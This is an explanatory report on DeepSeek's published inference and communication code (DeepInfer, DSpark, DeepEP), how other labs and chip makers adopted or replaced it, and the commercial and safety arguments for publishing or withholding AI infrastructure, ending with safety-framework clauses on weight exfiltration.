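The CPU has to plan the next step before the current step's results exist. *DeepSeek 又一开源重器* (郑, 2026) gives the example of a request with 1,000 tokens in its cache. DeepInfer can accept more than one token at a time, so the current step might add several more, but the CPU can't yet tell how many. The engine therefore reserves enough memory for all the possible tokens. Once the result is ready, a small GPU kernel corrects the length before the next attention step begins.

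Planning early complicates other tasks too. A request's position in the batch may change between steps, so the engine has to match each request with its earlier results. When a request finishes, the engine can't free its memory until the GPU has stopped using it. DeepSeek calls the method zero-overhead scheduling, but the GPU still has to wait whenever the CPU's work takes longer than its own.

V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, in addition to its 552 billion main parameters. DeepSeek keeps the tables in the machines' main memory during inference. Which entries the model uses depends only on the text, so the engine can also fetch these ahead of time, by RDMA, while the GPU computes the first layer.

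### Wide expert parallelism

DeepSeek recommends spreading the experts over 2 to 8 GPUs for prefill and 64 to 128 for decoding. Prefill has enough tokens to keep the experts busy even in a small group, but decoding has to pool tokens from many GPUs. V4.1-Flash has 384 routed experts per layer, and each token uses six of them. With 256 tokens per GPU, as in Li and colleagues' example, each expert would average 4 tokens on a single GPU, 256 in a group of 64 and 512 in a group of 128.

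With 64 GPUs, each GPU also holds only six routed experts per layer, or slightly more if the operator copies heavily used experts to balance the load. It therefore reads far fewer weights from memory at each step and has more room for users' KV caches.

The GPUs in a group have to stay synchronized because they exchange tokens in every layer. If some began prefill while others continued decoding, their transfers wouldn't match. When the same GPUs handle both phases, DeepInfer holds a vote among them before it switches. It then checks that at least one GPU has enough free memory to start a prompt. GPUs with no prompt to process run an empty step so that the exchange can still happen.

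The smallest deployment that DeepSeek calls efficient has 64 GPUs for prefill and 64 for decoding. The decoding GPUs form a single group, at the lower end of the recommended size range. The prefill GPUs would form at least eight groups, so there are probably 64 of them because that many are needed to keep the decoding GPUs supplied. An operator with fewer GPUs can still run the engine, but each GPU would have to read more weights for fewer tokens.

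### DSpark: guessing several tokens at once

Decoding leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused, and speculative decoding puts some of it to work. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The engine accepts a proposed token x with probability

min(1, p(x) ÷ q(x))

where p(x) is the probability the main model gives to x and q(x) is the probability the draft model gives to it. At the first rejection, the engine discards the remaining proposals and takes a replacement token from the main model. This rule gives the output exactly the same probabilities as ordinary decoding, so users get faster answers with no loss of quality.

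DeepInfer uses a draft system called DSpark, which proposes five tokens at a time. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer network that predicts all five tokens at once, which is faster than predicting them one by one. But the predictions are independent, so they may not fit together. If the answer could begin with either "of course" or "no problem", the network might propose "of problem". A second, much smaller component therefore goes through the positions in order and adjusts each prediction to suit the token before it.

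A third component estimates the chance that each token will pass the check if all the earlier ones do. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that a token survives, since it counts only if everything before it passes too. The engine then chooses how many draft tokens to check so as to maximise:

throughput = expected number of accepted tokens × steps per second

Checking another token raises the first number but may lower the second. Suppose the engine expects 300 accepted tokens from a step, across all its users, and each extra token makes the step 0.1% slower. A draft token is then worth checking only if its chance of surviving is above 0.3. The table shows two requests, one for code with a 95% chance at each position and one for casual chat with a 60% chance:

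| Draft token | Chance of surviving, code | Chance of surviving, chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.08 |

The engine would check all five tokens for the code request and two for the chat request. If the server were quieter and the expected number of accepted tokens were only 30, the threshold would fall to 0.03 and the engine would check all ten.

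This choice must work with early scheduling, because the CPU needs the next batch's size before the latest estimates are ready. DSpark sets the total number of draft tokens using estimates from two steps earlier, then fills those slots with the current draft tokens most likely to be accepted.

Riley reports that choosing tokens this way cuts the number of draft tokens checked per step by about 30%. DeepSeek estimates that this raises throughput by 4–7% at its production load. The gain is much smaller than the cut, probably because the removed tokens account for only part of the work in each step.

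Cheng and colleagues report much larger gains, but they compare all of DSpark with DeepSeek's previous system, which proposed one token at a time. In live traffic at the same total throughput, DSpark generated each user's answer 60–85% faster on V4-Flash and 57–78% faster on V4-Pro. When DeepSeek required at least 80 tokens a second for each V4-Flash user, DSpark's total throughput was 51% higher. At 120 tokens a second it was 661% higher, but they caution that the old system could barely operate at that speed.

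The benefit also depends on what users ask for. In offline tests with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and seven draft tokens, each round produced an average of 5.6 tokens for mathematics, 5.1 for code and 3.5 for chat. DSpark does the same amount of drafting even when the text is hard to predict and the main model rejects most of the draft tokens.

DeepSeek has published DSpark's draft models for V4 and the code for training new ones. DSpark also works outside DeepInfer, and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* guide includes a setting for it. *TreeSpark* (2026) extends DSpark from a single sequence of guesses to a tree of alternatives.

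### DeepSeek's figures for the whole service

One DeepSeek cluster now serves 155 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.8 billion a second. This total includes input as well as the text the cluster generates. If the traffic resembles DeepSeek's December sample, most of the tokens are input that the engine loads from the cache with very little computation. Calculating the speed per GPU would require the number of GPUs and the share of cached tokens.

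DeepSeek also says that revenue at off-peak prices works out at $38 per GPU-hour, before the cost of chips, electricity and staff. In March 2025, it published a theoretical revenue of $562,027 a day for its V3 and R1 models, from an average of about 227 machines with eight H800 GPUs each, which is about $13 per GPU-hour. The new figure is roughly three times as high, but the model and prices have also changed, so the increase isn't due to the engine alone.

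All the performance benchmarks that DeepSeek published with DeepInfer in October 2026 ran on Nvidia chips, so they don't show how fast the engine is on Huawei's Ascend chips, which the code also supports.

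## Who has used the published code, and how far did it help them?

DeepEP's use since release is easier to trace than that of DeepSeek's other components because many teams have compared it with alternatives. Most users get it as part of a larger program, and Mao and colleagues list Nvidia's training framework Megatron-LM and the inference engines vLLM and SGLang among its adopters. Teams that used it to replace generic communication code on hardware like DeepSeek's usually gained a lot, but those with other chips, networks or frameworks had to redo much of the work.

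### Gains in training

PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* measures the effect of DeepEP alone. PyTorch and the cloud company Nebius trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 B200 GPUs, first with PyTorch's standard all-to-all exchange and then with DeepEP, which raised throughput by 32%, from 651 to 859 tokens a second. Also running the experts' matrix multiplications in MXFP8 raised it to 918.

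The baseline was slow, however. If these figures are per GPU, which seems likely from their size, 859 tokens a second is about 190 trillion operations a second, less than a tenth of a B200's peak for 16-bit numbers. Nvidia reports 1,048 trillion for the same model on its GB200 systems, which contain similar GPUs. The gain from DeepEP might therefore be larger or smaller than 32% on a well-tuned training system.

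Megatron Core, the main library in Megatron-LM, offers DeepEP as a communication option. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that even with DeepEP, communication between experts took 30–40% of each training step for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s. Nvidia cut that to under 5% with a schedule that overlaps communication with computation, which it describes as similar to DualPipe. With this overlap, however, DeepEP occupied 20 SMs on each GPU, and matrix multiplication became about 20% less efficient.

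### Nvidia's own versions

Nvidia wrote a second library, HybridEP, which also sends individual tokens but aims to use fewer SMs. Nvidia compared it with the standard all-to-all exchange, using 256 experts and DeepSeek-V3's vector length. The table gives the time for one dispatch in microseconds:

| GPUs sharing the experts | H100, standard | H100, HybridEP | GB200, standard | GB200, HybridEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
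| 8 | 1,265 | 661 | 735 | 391 |
| 16 | 5,774 | 1,485 | 743 | 578 |
| 64 | 9,164 | 4,626 | 930 | 675 |

On H100s, HybridEP's advantage is largest with 16 GPUs, the point at which tokens first have to leave the machine and removing duplicate copies starts to help. In a GB200 rack, NVLink connects all 64 GPUs, and HybridEP is only 1.4 times as fast as the standard exchange at that size, or 1.1 times for combine. The real gap is somewhat larger, because these times leave out the token sorting that the standard exchange also requires. Even so, a lab with the newest racks has less to gain from a specialised library than DeepSeek had with its H800s.

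Nvidia later combined the two designs in NCCL EP, an extension of its standard communication library. The kernels for small batches come from DeepEP and those for large batches from HybridEP. Nvidia reorganised the memory that DeepEP's small-batch method reserves, reducing it about 14-fold for 64 GPUs and 512 experts. But the paper *NCCL EP* reports that vLLM's throughput was 7–10% lower with the new library than with DeepEP when serving a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 8 to 32 H100s. Nvidia still calls the interface experimental.

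Nvidia's inference team also drew on DeepSeek's work. Nvidia's *Scaling Expert Parallelism in TensorRT-LLM* credits DeepEP, EPLB, DeepSeek's technical report and the SGLang team, and describes new communication kernels for GB200 racks.

Other companies have used DeepEP mainly as a baseline to outperform. The coding company Cursor compared its training kernel, Mixture-of-Kittens, with DeepEP and other baselines. Sul and colleagues report that the new kernel made Cursor's production training 1.41 times as fast across several racks of 72 GPUs. The speedup was well below the kernel's best laboratory result of 2.37 times because a training step includes much besides the expert layers.

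### Other networks and other chips

DeepEP's official version needs Nvidia GPUs and Nvidia network cards. Mao and colleagues explain that supporting other hardware the same way would take separate work for each pairing of GPU and network card, because the GPU has to write directly to the card's registers, which each maker lays out differently. With three makers of GPUs and four of network cards, that would mean twelve versions.

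Mao and colleagues built UEP, also called UCCL-EP, by adding about 21,000 lines of C++ to DeepEP. They kept DeepEP's interface, so programs written for DeepEP can use UEP without changes. UEP needs only one version per GPU maker, because its CPU threads reach every network card through the same standard interface. Porting it to AMD GPUs and Amazon's network cards took three person-months.

Part of that work concerned the order of messages. DeepEP sends data and then a signal that the data have arrived, but Amazon's cards may deliver the signal first, and the receiving GPU would then read old data from memory. In UEP, the receiving CPU tracks which data have arrived and holds back the signal until all the data are there.

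The gains depend on the workload:

- **Training on Amazon's cloud.** With 32 H200 GPUs, UEP raised training speed by 12–24% over NCCL. The models were Qwen3-235B and a DeepSeek-V3 cut down to 12 layers.
- **Training on AMD.** With 128 MI300X GPUs and a DeepSeek-V3 cut to 32 layers, throughput was 7–45% higher than with AMD's standard library.
- **Inference on Amazon's cloud.** SGLang processed 62,000 tokens a second with UEP and 44,000 with NCCL for Qwen3-235B on 32 GPUs. For DeepSeek-R1 on 16 GPUs, the gain was only about 5%.

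On H100s with Nvidia's own network cards, which both libraries support, UEP's dispatch took at most 5% longer than DeepEP's for large batches. The gap was larger for small batches, where going through the CPU matters more.

AMD has its own library for this purpose, MORI, and DeepSeek lists an AMD branch of DeepEP that uses MORI for small batches. Mao and colleagues measured a small-batch dispatch across 32 MI300X GPUs at 157 microseconds with MORI and 224 with UEP. At the time, MORI officially supported only Nvidia's network cards, so AMD's GPUs needed a competitor's hardware to get the faster result.

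Chinese chip makers have also adapted the code. Moore Threads, a Beijing GPU designer, announced versions of FlashMLA, DeepEP and DeepGEMM for its own chips soon after Open Source Week. Its MT-DeepEP offers the same dispatch and combine operations as DeepEP, so engineers don't have to redesign the programs that call them. Its speed may differ, though, because the underlying kernels have to be rewritten for each chip. FlashMLA's documentation also links to versions for chips from MetaX, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX and Intellifusion. DeepSeek itself published code for Huawei's Ascend chips.

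Some machines can run neither DeepEP nor its most portable descendant, UCCL-EP. Finn (2026), in *UCCL-EP*, gives the example of Isambard-AI, the UK's national AI supercomputer. It has Nvidia chips, but its HPE Slingshot network doesn't let a GPU start a transfer. Finn's company, Doubleword, has an allocation on the machine and was working on adding Slingshot support to UCCL-EP in June 2026. Until that work is finished, Isambard-AI's users can't run the kernels that Finn considers crucial for cheap inference.

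### Reproducing DeepSeek's serving speed

The SGLang team made the most direct attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results. In May 2025, about ten weeks after Open Source Week, it published tests of DeepSeek-V3 on 12 rented machines with eight H100s each. The team had added DeepEP, DeepGEMM and EPLB to SGLang and separated prefill from decoding, as DeepSeek does.

DeepSeek had published two kinds of figures to compare with. One was the average throughput of its live service, and the other came from the recordings it released in Open Source Week. The table shows tokens a second per machine:

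| | Prefill | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's live service, H800, without cached input | 32,200 | 14,800 |
| DeepSeek's recordings, H800 | 62,713 | 18,598 |
| SGLang, H100, as measured | 50,302 | 22,282 |
| SGLang, H100, with simulated improvements | 59,337 | 17,373 |

For prefill with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, SGLang was 20% slower than DeepSeek's recordings. Uneven load across the experts explained most of the difference, since the gap shrank to about 5% when the team simulated a perfect balance.

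SGLang decoded 22,282 tokens a second, more than DeepSeek's figure, but its requests had only about 2,000 tokens of earlier text, half as many as in the recordings. With 4,000 tokens and a simulation of DeepSeek's speculative decoding, SGLang was 7% slower than DeepSeek. That test used 72 GPUs for decoding, while DeepSeek's service used groups of 144.

These results suggest the published components, together with DeepSeek's descriptions of its system, were enough for a skilled outside team to reach most of DeepSeek's performance. They don't show that SGLang could match DeepSeek's whole service. The team tested prefill and decoding separately, assuming the other phase would always keep up, and a live service has to handle changing traffic. The H100 also has faster NVLink than the H800, which should have helped SGLang. The team estimated its cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a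 fifth of what DeepSeek then charged, but that excludes the cost of idle capacity, which any real service has.

Load balance remained a problem. More than a year later, *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, described two further remedies. LMSYS's Waterfill decides where to process each token's shared expert, so that less busy GPUs can do more of that work. DeepSeek's LPLB divides tokens among the copies of popular experts by solving a small optimisation problem, and SGLang's engineers made it an option that operators can switch on.

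Newer chips have since changed the comparison. In June 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 7,583 tokens a second per GPU for decoding on GB200s, 2.7 times SGLang's H100 result. By February 2026, engineers from Meta and Nvidia had reached 10,100 with vLLM, up from 2,200 in vLLM's earlier tests on H200s. Each request in the newer test had 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, and decoding used only eight GB200s, compared with DeepSeek's groups of 144 GPUs (vLLM, 2026). Hardware and software both contributed to these gains, but the published totals don't show how much each added.

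### What came back to DeepSeek

DeepSeek has received a good deal of engineering in return. The documentation for *DeepEP* lists experimental branches from several companies:

- Tencent, which had already sped up version 1, removed a copying step between PyTorch's memory and DeepEP's own buffers. This reduces the number of SMs the library needs.
- Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, moved the work of sending data over the network off the SMs. It also made small-batch combine overlap with the matrix multiplication before it.
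- HybridEP exists as a branch too, and adds support for larger NVLink systems and for machines without NVLink.

The documentation also links to outside projects, including UCCL-EP and DeepXTrace, an Ant Group tool for finding the GPU that is slowing down the others.

Most of these contributions are in separate branches or repositories, so a user who installs the main version doesn't automatically get them. Nvidia's communication code is an exception, since DeepEP version 2 uses NCCL by default. DeepSeek thanks the NCCL team for its support, and Nvidia benefits in return because a widely used library depends on NCCL.

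DeepSeek was using open software before it released anything of its own. Its internal engine began as a copy of vLLM, and DeepInfer appears to derive from that engine. vLLM in turn adopted DeepEP and Mega MoE. It's hard to say which side has gained more, but DeepSeek would have had to write much more code itself if vLLM had been closed.

### A month of tuning at Nous Research

Nous Research, a US developer of open models, published a diary of its attempt to use DeepEP on B200 GPUs, titled *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP*. Its engineers connected the library to their own version of TorchTitan, PyTorch's training framework. At first, spreading the experts over more GPUs slowed training. Throughput fell from 6,599 tokens a second with two GPUs per group to 4,624 with four, and one DeepEP kernel took 38% of GPU time.

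The cause was DeepEP's default setting of 24 SMs, which left each block of threads with more work as the group grew. DeepEP's tuning program crashed whenever this number changed during a run, so the engineers had to fix the program before they could try other values. With 128 SMs, dispatch time fell from 280 to 122 microseconds and combine time from 334 to 127.

That setting leaves only 20 of a B200's 148 SMs for arithmetic while tokens are moving. This makes sense when the GPU has little else to do during the exchange. It would be a poor choice for DeepSeek, whose training overlaps communication with computation and needs most of the SMs for computation.

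Nous Research concludes that it reached 57% of the theoretical NVLink speed, against 34% for DeepSeek. The comparison is unfair to DeepSeek because it assumes an H800's NVLink can carry 450 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek measured a practical limit of about 160 on those chips, and DeepEP reached 153.

The next problem after communication was two operations that took about half of each training step, mostly because the CPU was slow to launch work on the GPU. The engineers traced unstable training to a router whose weights all started at zero, which sent every token to the first GPU. They also found that PyTorch's grouped matrix multiplication produced wrong gradients for experts that received no tokens.

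After almost four weeks of work, the engineers had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model training at 15,057 tokens a second per GPU. They had measured 14,796 two weeks earlier, so most of the later work went into fixing errors and recovering lost speed. Throughput fell by only 6% between 8 and 128 GPUs, but the model's experts fitted within one machine, so the test didn't use the part of DeepEP that sends tokens across a network.

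### Why Open Athena wrote its own kernels

Open Athena had a harder task, and DeepSeek's kernels were less directly useful to it. Its Marin project develops models in public, including the code, data and failed experiments. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the project had grown from one full-time employee to ten within about a year. Marin started at Stanford University and had trained its earlier large models mostly on Google's TPU chips.

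The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang donated the hardware, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The Marin team received 768 GB200 GPUs in mid-July 2026 and wanted the best model it could finish by December. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a schedule of about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Every week, the engineers asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model than starting at once.

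Their first plan used fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) instead of expert parallelism. Under FSDP, each GPU stores a slice of every layer's weights and collects the other slices just before it needs them. This works well inside one rack, where NVLink is fast, but the largest model that fitted had 360 billion parameters, about 97% of them in experts. Wojdyla explains that switching to expert parallelism allowed them to fit a model about 50% larger, with the same 23 billion parameters active for each token.

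The engineers then tried off-the-shelf kernels before writing their own. The main obstacle seems to have been the software around the kernels. Marin is built on JAX, Google's framework, whose XLA compiler prepares the whole computation in advance. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), which draws on the project's public records, reports that the team found no existing expert-parallel software that was fast enough for JAX on GPUs.

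DeepEP's documented interface is for PyTorch. The size of its transfers also depends on where the router sends each token, while JAX programs normally fix the size of every array beforehand. AMD's *Dropless MoE Training in JAX with Primus-Turbo* describes the usual compromise, which is to give each expert a fixed amount of space and discard any tokens that don't fit. Keeping every token in pure JAX takes too much memory for large models. AMD solved the problem by connecting DeepEP's dispatch and combine operations to JAX, but it did so for its own GPUs. NCCL EP doesn't require PyTorch, but its kernels for large batches were unfinished when Nvidia introduced it.

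The rack also gave Open Athena less reason to use DeepEP. Open Athena could spread its 384 experts over 64 GPUs joined by NVLink, so tokens didn't have to cross the slower network to reach an expert. Nvidia's measurements of HybridEP suggest that specialised libraries have a fairly small advantage in that arrangement.

Open Athena's kernel used the fixed-space method. Suppose four experts have room for 100 tokens each and receive 130, 100, 90 and 80. The first expert discards 30 tokens, so 7.5% of the 400 assignments are lost, even though the third and fourth experts have unused space. A discarded token still goes through its other experts but misses the first expert's contribution.

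In the real run, the software dropped 3.4% of assignments. Each token has eight routed experts, so if the losses were random, about 24% of tokens would lose at least one expert in any given layer. The team limited the damage in several ways. Two shared experts, which do about a third of the expert computation, process every token even when its routed assignments are dropped. The model also compresses each token to half its length before dispatch, which halves the traffic.

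Training began with short texts of 4,096 tokens for the same reason. Tokens from one document tend to go to the same experts, so a batch of many short texts spreads its tokens more evenly than a batch of a few long ones. According to Huxiu, the share of dropped tokens in earlier experiments rose from about 7% to 40% as text length grew from 4,000 to 65,000 tokens. The new kernel cut the share for short texts to about 3%, but the team warned that it might fail with long ones.

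The team replaced that kernel during the run. Dial marks a switch to a "ragged" exchange, in which GPUs can send one another different amounts of data. The team also extended the text length to 16,000 and then 65,000 tokens. Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens, almost four weeks before the date the team had announced.

The 21.5% utilisation that Open Athena reported in September was enough to meet its deadline, but it left a lot of computing power unused. Each GPU performed roughly 500 trillion operations a second, about half of what Nvidia reports for DeepSeek-V3 with Megatron Core on the same type of chip. Better kernels would not have closed the whole gap, because the models differ and Nvidia's figure probably benefits from eight-bit arithmetic. Moving to Megatron Core might have closed part of it, but the team had about 25 days to prepare, and switching would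 have put at risk anown process of its own that had already trained two models to within 1% of their predicted loss.

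## How have labs weighed openness against secrecy and security?

DeepSeek says it publishes infrastructure code to speed up progress and lower the cost of AI, and the obstacles to publishing that it has named are practical. Developers of closed models have more often cited competition and safety as reasons for secrecy. Their safety frameworks focus mainly on protecting model weights, and less on protecting the code that trains and runs the models.

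### DeepSeek's stated reasons

In February 2025, DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) described shared code as "collective momentum that accelerates the journey" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Two months later, DeepSeek added that it owed its progress to open-source software and wanted to give something back. It also said its first releases had already led to collaborations and useful bug fixes.

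By October 2026 DeepSeek was putting more weight on cost. When it announced DeepInfer, it argued that an inference engine's efficiency directly determines how much computing and electricity an AI service needs, Global Times reported. 观察者网's *DeepSeek才是真正的OpenAI* (2026) quotes the end of the statement, where DeepSeek hopes for fairer, more transparent AI services and less wasted energy.

The cost argument is sound for each request, but it may not hold for total energy use. If better software halves the energy per token and people then use three times as many tokens, total use rises by 50%.

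At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, DeepSeek research engineer Gao Xi said that in AI competition "the opponent is not other model developers but the passing time", according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026). On this view, it doesn't matter which company builds AGI, because everyone will benefit from results such as medical breakthroughs. A lab that finds a cheaper way to train or a better model design should therefore publish it at once so that others can test and use it, and should quickly apply solutions that other labs find first.

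Gao was talking about methods, and DeepSeek described the parts missing from DeepInfer without publishing their code. That may explain how the company reconciles this view with the omissions.

### Liang Wenfeng on moats and recruitment

In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, the interviewer asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, what would stop competitors from copying the company's new attention design, MLA. Liang replied that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that accumulated know-how and could keep innovating.

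Liang also said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, and called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He said that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that a company that contributes earns respect and is more attractive to work for.

These arguments depend on copying being slow. Liang said that technology has no real secrets but takes time and money to replicate, and gave Nvidia's chips as an example. Publishing a kernel removes much of that delay, because another engineer can install it in an afternoon. The argument applies better to the skills needed to adapt the kernel to a new chip or run it across a large cluster.

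A longer account comes from a leaked transcript of Liang's 2026 meeting with investors. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) reproduces and annotates a version collated by Tencent Tech. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript, and it appears to contain transcription errors. In one passage, for example, Liang seems to describe *not* open-sourcing as a useful concession, although he defends open source everywhere else.

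In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek may open-source even its strongest model and that keeping a model closed does not necessarily bring any benefit. He hopes other companies will deploy DeepSeek's models and is willing to help competitors such as Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. He says open source has no effect on DeepSeek's business, because running a model is difficult and running it cheaply is much harder.

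Liang made these remarks about models, months before DeepSeek released DeepInfer. The engine makes it easier for everyone else to run models cheaply, which weakens the protection he was relying on but doesn't remove it, because outsiders still need many GPUs, skilled engineers and their own cache manager. Thibault Jaigu, who runs the AI infrastructure company Requesty, told 观察者网 that anyone can now host DeepSeek's model, but that running it efficiently still takes some skill.

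### The commercial case for publishing

A company can gain from publishing code even if it never charges for it. The simplest gain is that outsiders may improve the code for free. Tencent's work on DeepSeek's DeepEP library, for instance, made it up to twice as fast on one type of network. DeepSeek had said it was short of engineers, and it would otherwise have had to pay its own to do this work.

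Common standards are another benefit. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that releasing the company's server and data-centre designs had saved it billions of dollars because suppliers standardised on them. Software can work the same way. Once vLLM and SGLang supported DeepEP's way of exchanging tokens, network and chip makers had a reason to support it too, and new DeepSeek models that use the same method became easier for others to run. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* credits Moonshot's serving platform, Mooncake, with raising the general standard of deployment.

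Published code also gives a lab more influence over chip makers. A chip maker can run the lab's kernels, see where its own hardware is slow and fix the problem in the next version. In April 2025, DeepSeek promised to share its inference work with hardware partners as well as open-source projects before each launch.

This matters especially to a Chinese lab that can't rely on buying Nvidia's best chips. In 2024 Liang said many Chinese chip projects struggled because they lacked a technical community and received only second-hand information. The leaked minutes suggest he still wanted to build such a community two years later. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors that DeepSeek bought Huawei chips mainly to support a domestic hardware ecosystem.

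According to the transcript, Liang also said that DeepSeek wrote TileLang, trained V3 with it and barely depended on Nvidia's software any more. This is hard to reconcile with DeepGEMM, which was published two months after V3 and still relied on Nvidia's compiler. Liang may have meant a later version of V3, or the transcript may be wrong. TileLang makes it easier to move kernels between chips, but the passage is weak evidence of how early DeepSeek began to use it.

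Chip makers have a more straightforward commercial reason to release software. Economists call two products complements when people use them together and a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Nvidia sells GPUs, so free software that makes a cluster of GPUs more useful can increase its sales. This helps explain why Nvidia would publish Run:ai's source code after buying the company.

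Meta has a weaker version of the same incentive. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business, so cheap models did not threaten its revenue. But a year later he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

The complements argument fits DeepSeek less well, since it sells access to its models. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?* concludes that the argument makes sense for Meta but not for a company that only develops AI. It may still apply to infrastructure code to a limited extent. DeepInfer makes DeepSeek's model cheaper to host, which should attract more users to the model, but some of them will buy the service from another company.

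### Motives that commentators infer

Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at the code-hosting company GitHub, thinks pride is part of the explanation. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next*, he describes a generation of Chinese engineers who learned from Western open-source software and now want Western companies to use theirs. Many of them feel that foreigners dismiss Chinese technology as copied. Xu also sees a recruiting pitch in Liang's interviews, because DeepSeek can offer engineers freedom and public recognition that larger companies may not.

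According to a podcast summary on Brapodd, Tiezhen Wang, an engineer who has worked at Hugging Face, argues that open-source work gives researchers public credit they can take to their next job. DeepSeek's repositories name the engineers who wrote them. This credit can attract good people, but it also helps competitors identify whom to hire. Xu had heard that Xiaomi recruited an important contributor to DeepSeek-V3.

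Liang's own remarks about respect and accomplishment support part of this account. National pride is a more speculative motive for particular releases. Liang has said that China should contribute to technology instead of only using what others invent, but in its statements about the code, DeepSeek emphasises the open-source community and AGI.

Xu's other explanation has held up less well. In early 2025 he argued that DeepSeek could share so much because its parent hedge fund paid for everything and nobody expected a profit. DeepSeek has since taken outside money. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) reports that it raised 50 billion yuan in May 2026, 40% of it from Liang. Five months later DeepSeek published its inference engine, a bigger step toward openness than any it had taken when the hedge fund was its only backer.

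Liang may have kept enough control to ignore commercial pressure. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reports that he told investors during the fundraising that open-source AGI research would come before commercialisation. Investors who joined on those terms would have had little reason to object to DeepInfer.

### The case for withholding

DeepSeek's reasons in April 2025 for withholding its engine all concerned the work of publishing it: the codebase had diverged, it was tied to internal tools, and there were too few maintainers. DeepSeek did not say that releasing the engine would be dangerous or would help competitors too much.

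DeepSeek's release of a single-model engine in October 2026 partly supports this explanation, because it avoided much of the work of supporting other users. But the parts DeepSeek still withheld are commercially valuable, so we can't tell from its actions alone whether it also had a competitive motive.

Other companies treat efficient serving as an advantage worth protecting. Bloomberg, as relayed by 观察者网, noted when DeepInfer came out that AI companies usually regard inference technology as a core strength and seldom publish it. A simple example shows why. Suppose two companies each pay $3 an hour for a GPU and sell tokens for $0.40 per million. The first produces 10 million tokens an hour, while the second has better software and produces 15 million:

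| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| Profit per million tokens | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Profit per GPU-hour | $1.00 | $3.00 |

Software that is 50% faster can triple the profit from each GPU. If a company with this advantage publishes its software, a slower competitor can catch up, and competition between the two may then lower prices.

Liang seems to accept that profits work this way. In Momentum Works' version of the meeting, he says that AI developers will differ only in time and cost, and that those who control costs well will "earn a bit more". He is also quoted as saying that DeepSeek sets prices to recover its equipment costs in about ten months. Ignoring electricity and staff, a competitor with the same software could charge up to a third less if it were willing to wait fifteen months.

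This might not worry Liang because, as he says elsewhere in the transcript, DeepSeek could double its price with almost no fall in the number of tokens its customers use, and it chooses not to maximise profit. If he is right about demand, few customers would leave for a slightly cheaper host even though the weights are public. But customers may become more sensitive to price as other hosts improve their service, and published inference code helps those hosts improve.

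Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, argued against openness more broadly, calling open source "a kind of IQ tax", meaning a cost people pay for not thinking carefully. He said free models are often more expensive once customers count the full cost of running them. Better public inference software weakens this argument by lowering that cost. Baidu has since released open models of its own.

Publishing kernels can also reveal details of a closed model's architecture. DeepSeek's tests of DeepGEMM use V3's vector length of 7,168, but this revealed nothing new because anyone could already download V3. A company that keeps its architecture secret would have to remove such details from its code, which might make the kernels less useful because engineers often tune them for one model's dimensions.

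In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, hardware and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Because it gave the two reasons together, readers couldn't tell which details it would have published if competition had not been a concern. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Such a delay protects a commercial lead but does little for safety unless the company uses the time to address a specific risk.

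### What the safety frameworks protect

A safety framework is a company's published plan for adding protections as its models become more dangerous. Most frameworks include rules against exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of a model out of the company's systems. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the version in which each clause appeared:

| Framework | Wording | What the clause covers |
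|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 (October 2024) | "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" | Weights |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, first version (December 2023) | "restricting access to critical know-how such as algorithmic secrets or model weights" | Weights and know-how |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, first version (May 2024) | "prevent the exfiltration of model weights" | Weights |
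| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | "security protections to prevent hacking or exfiltration" | High-risk models, with no separate rule for code |

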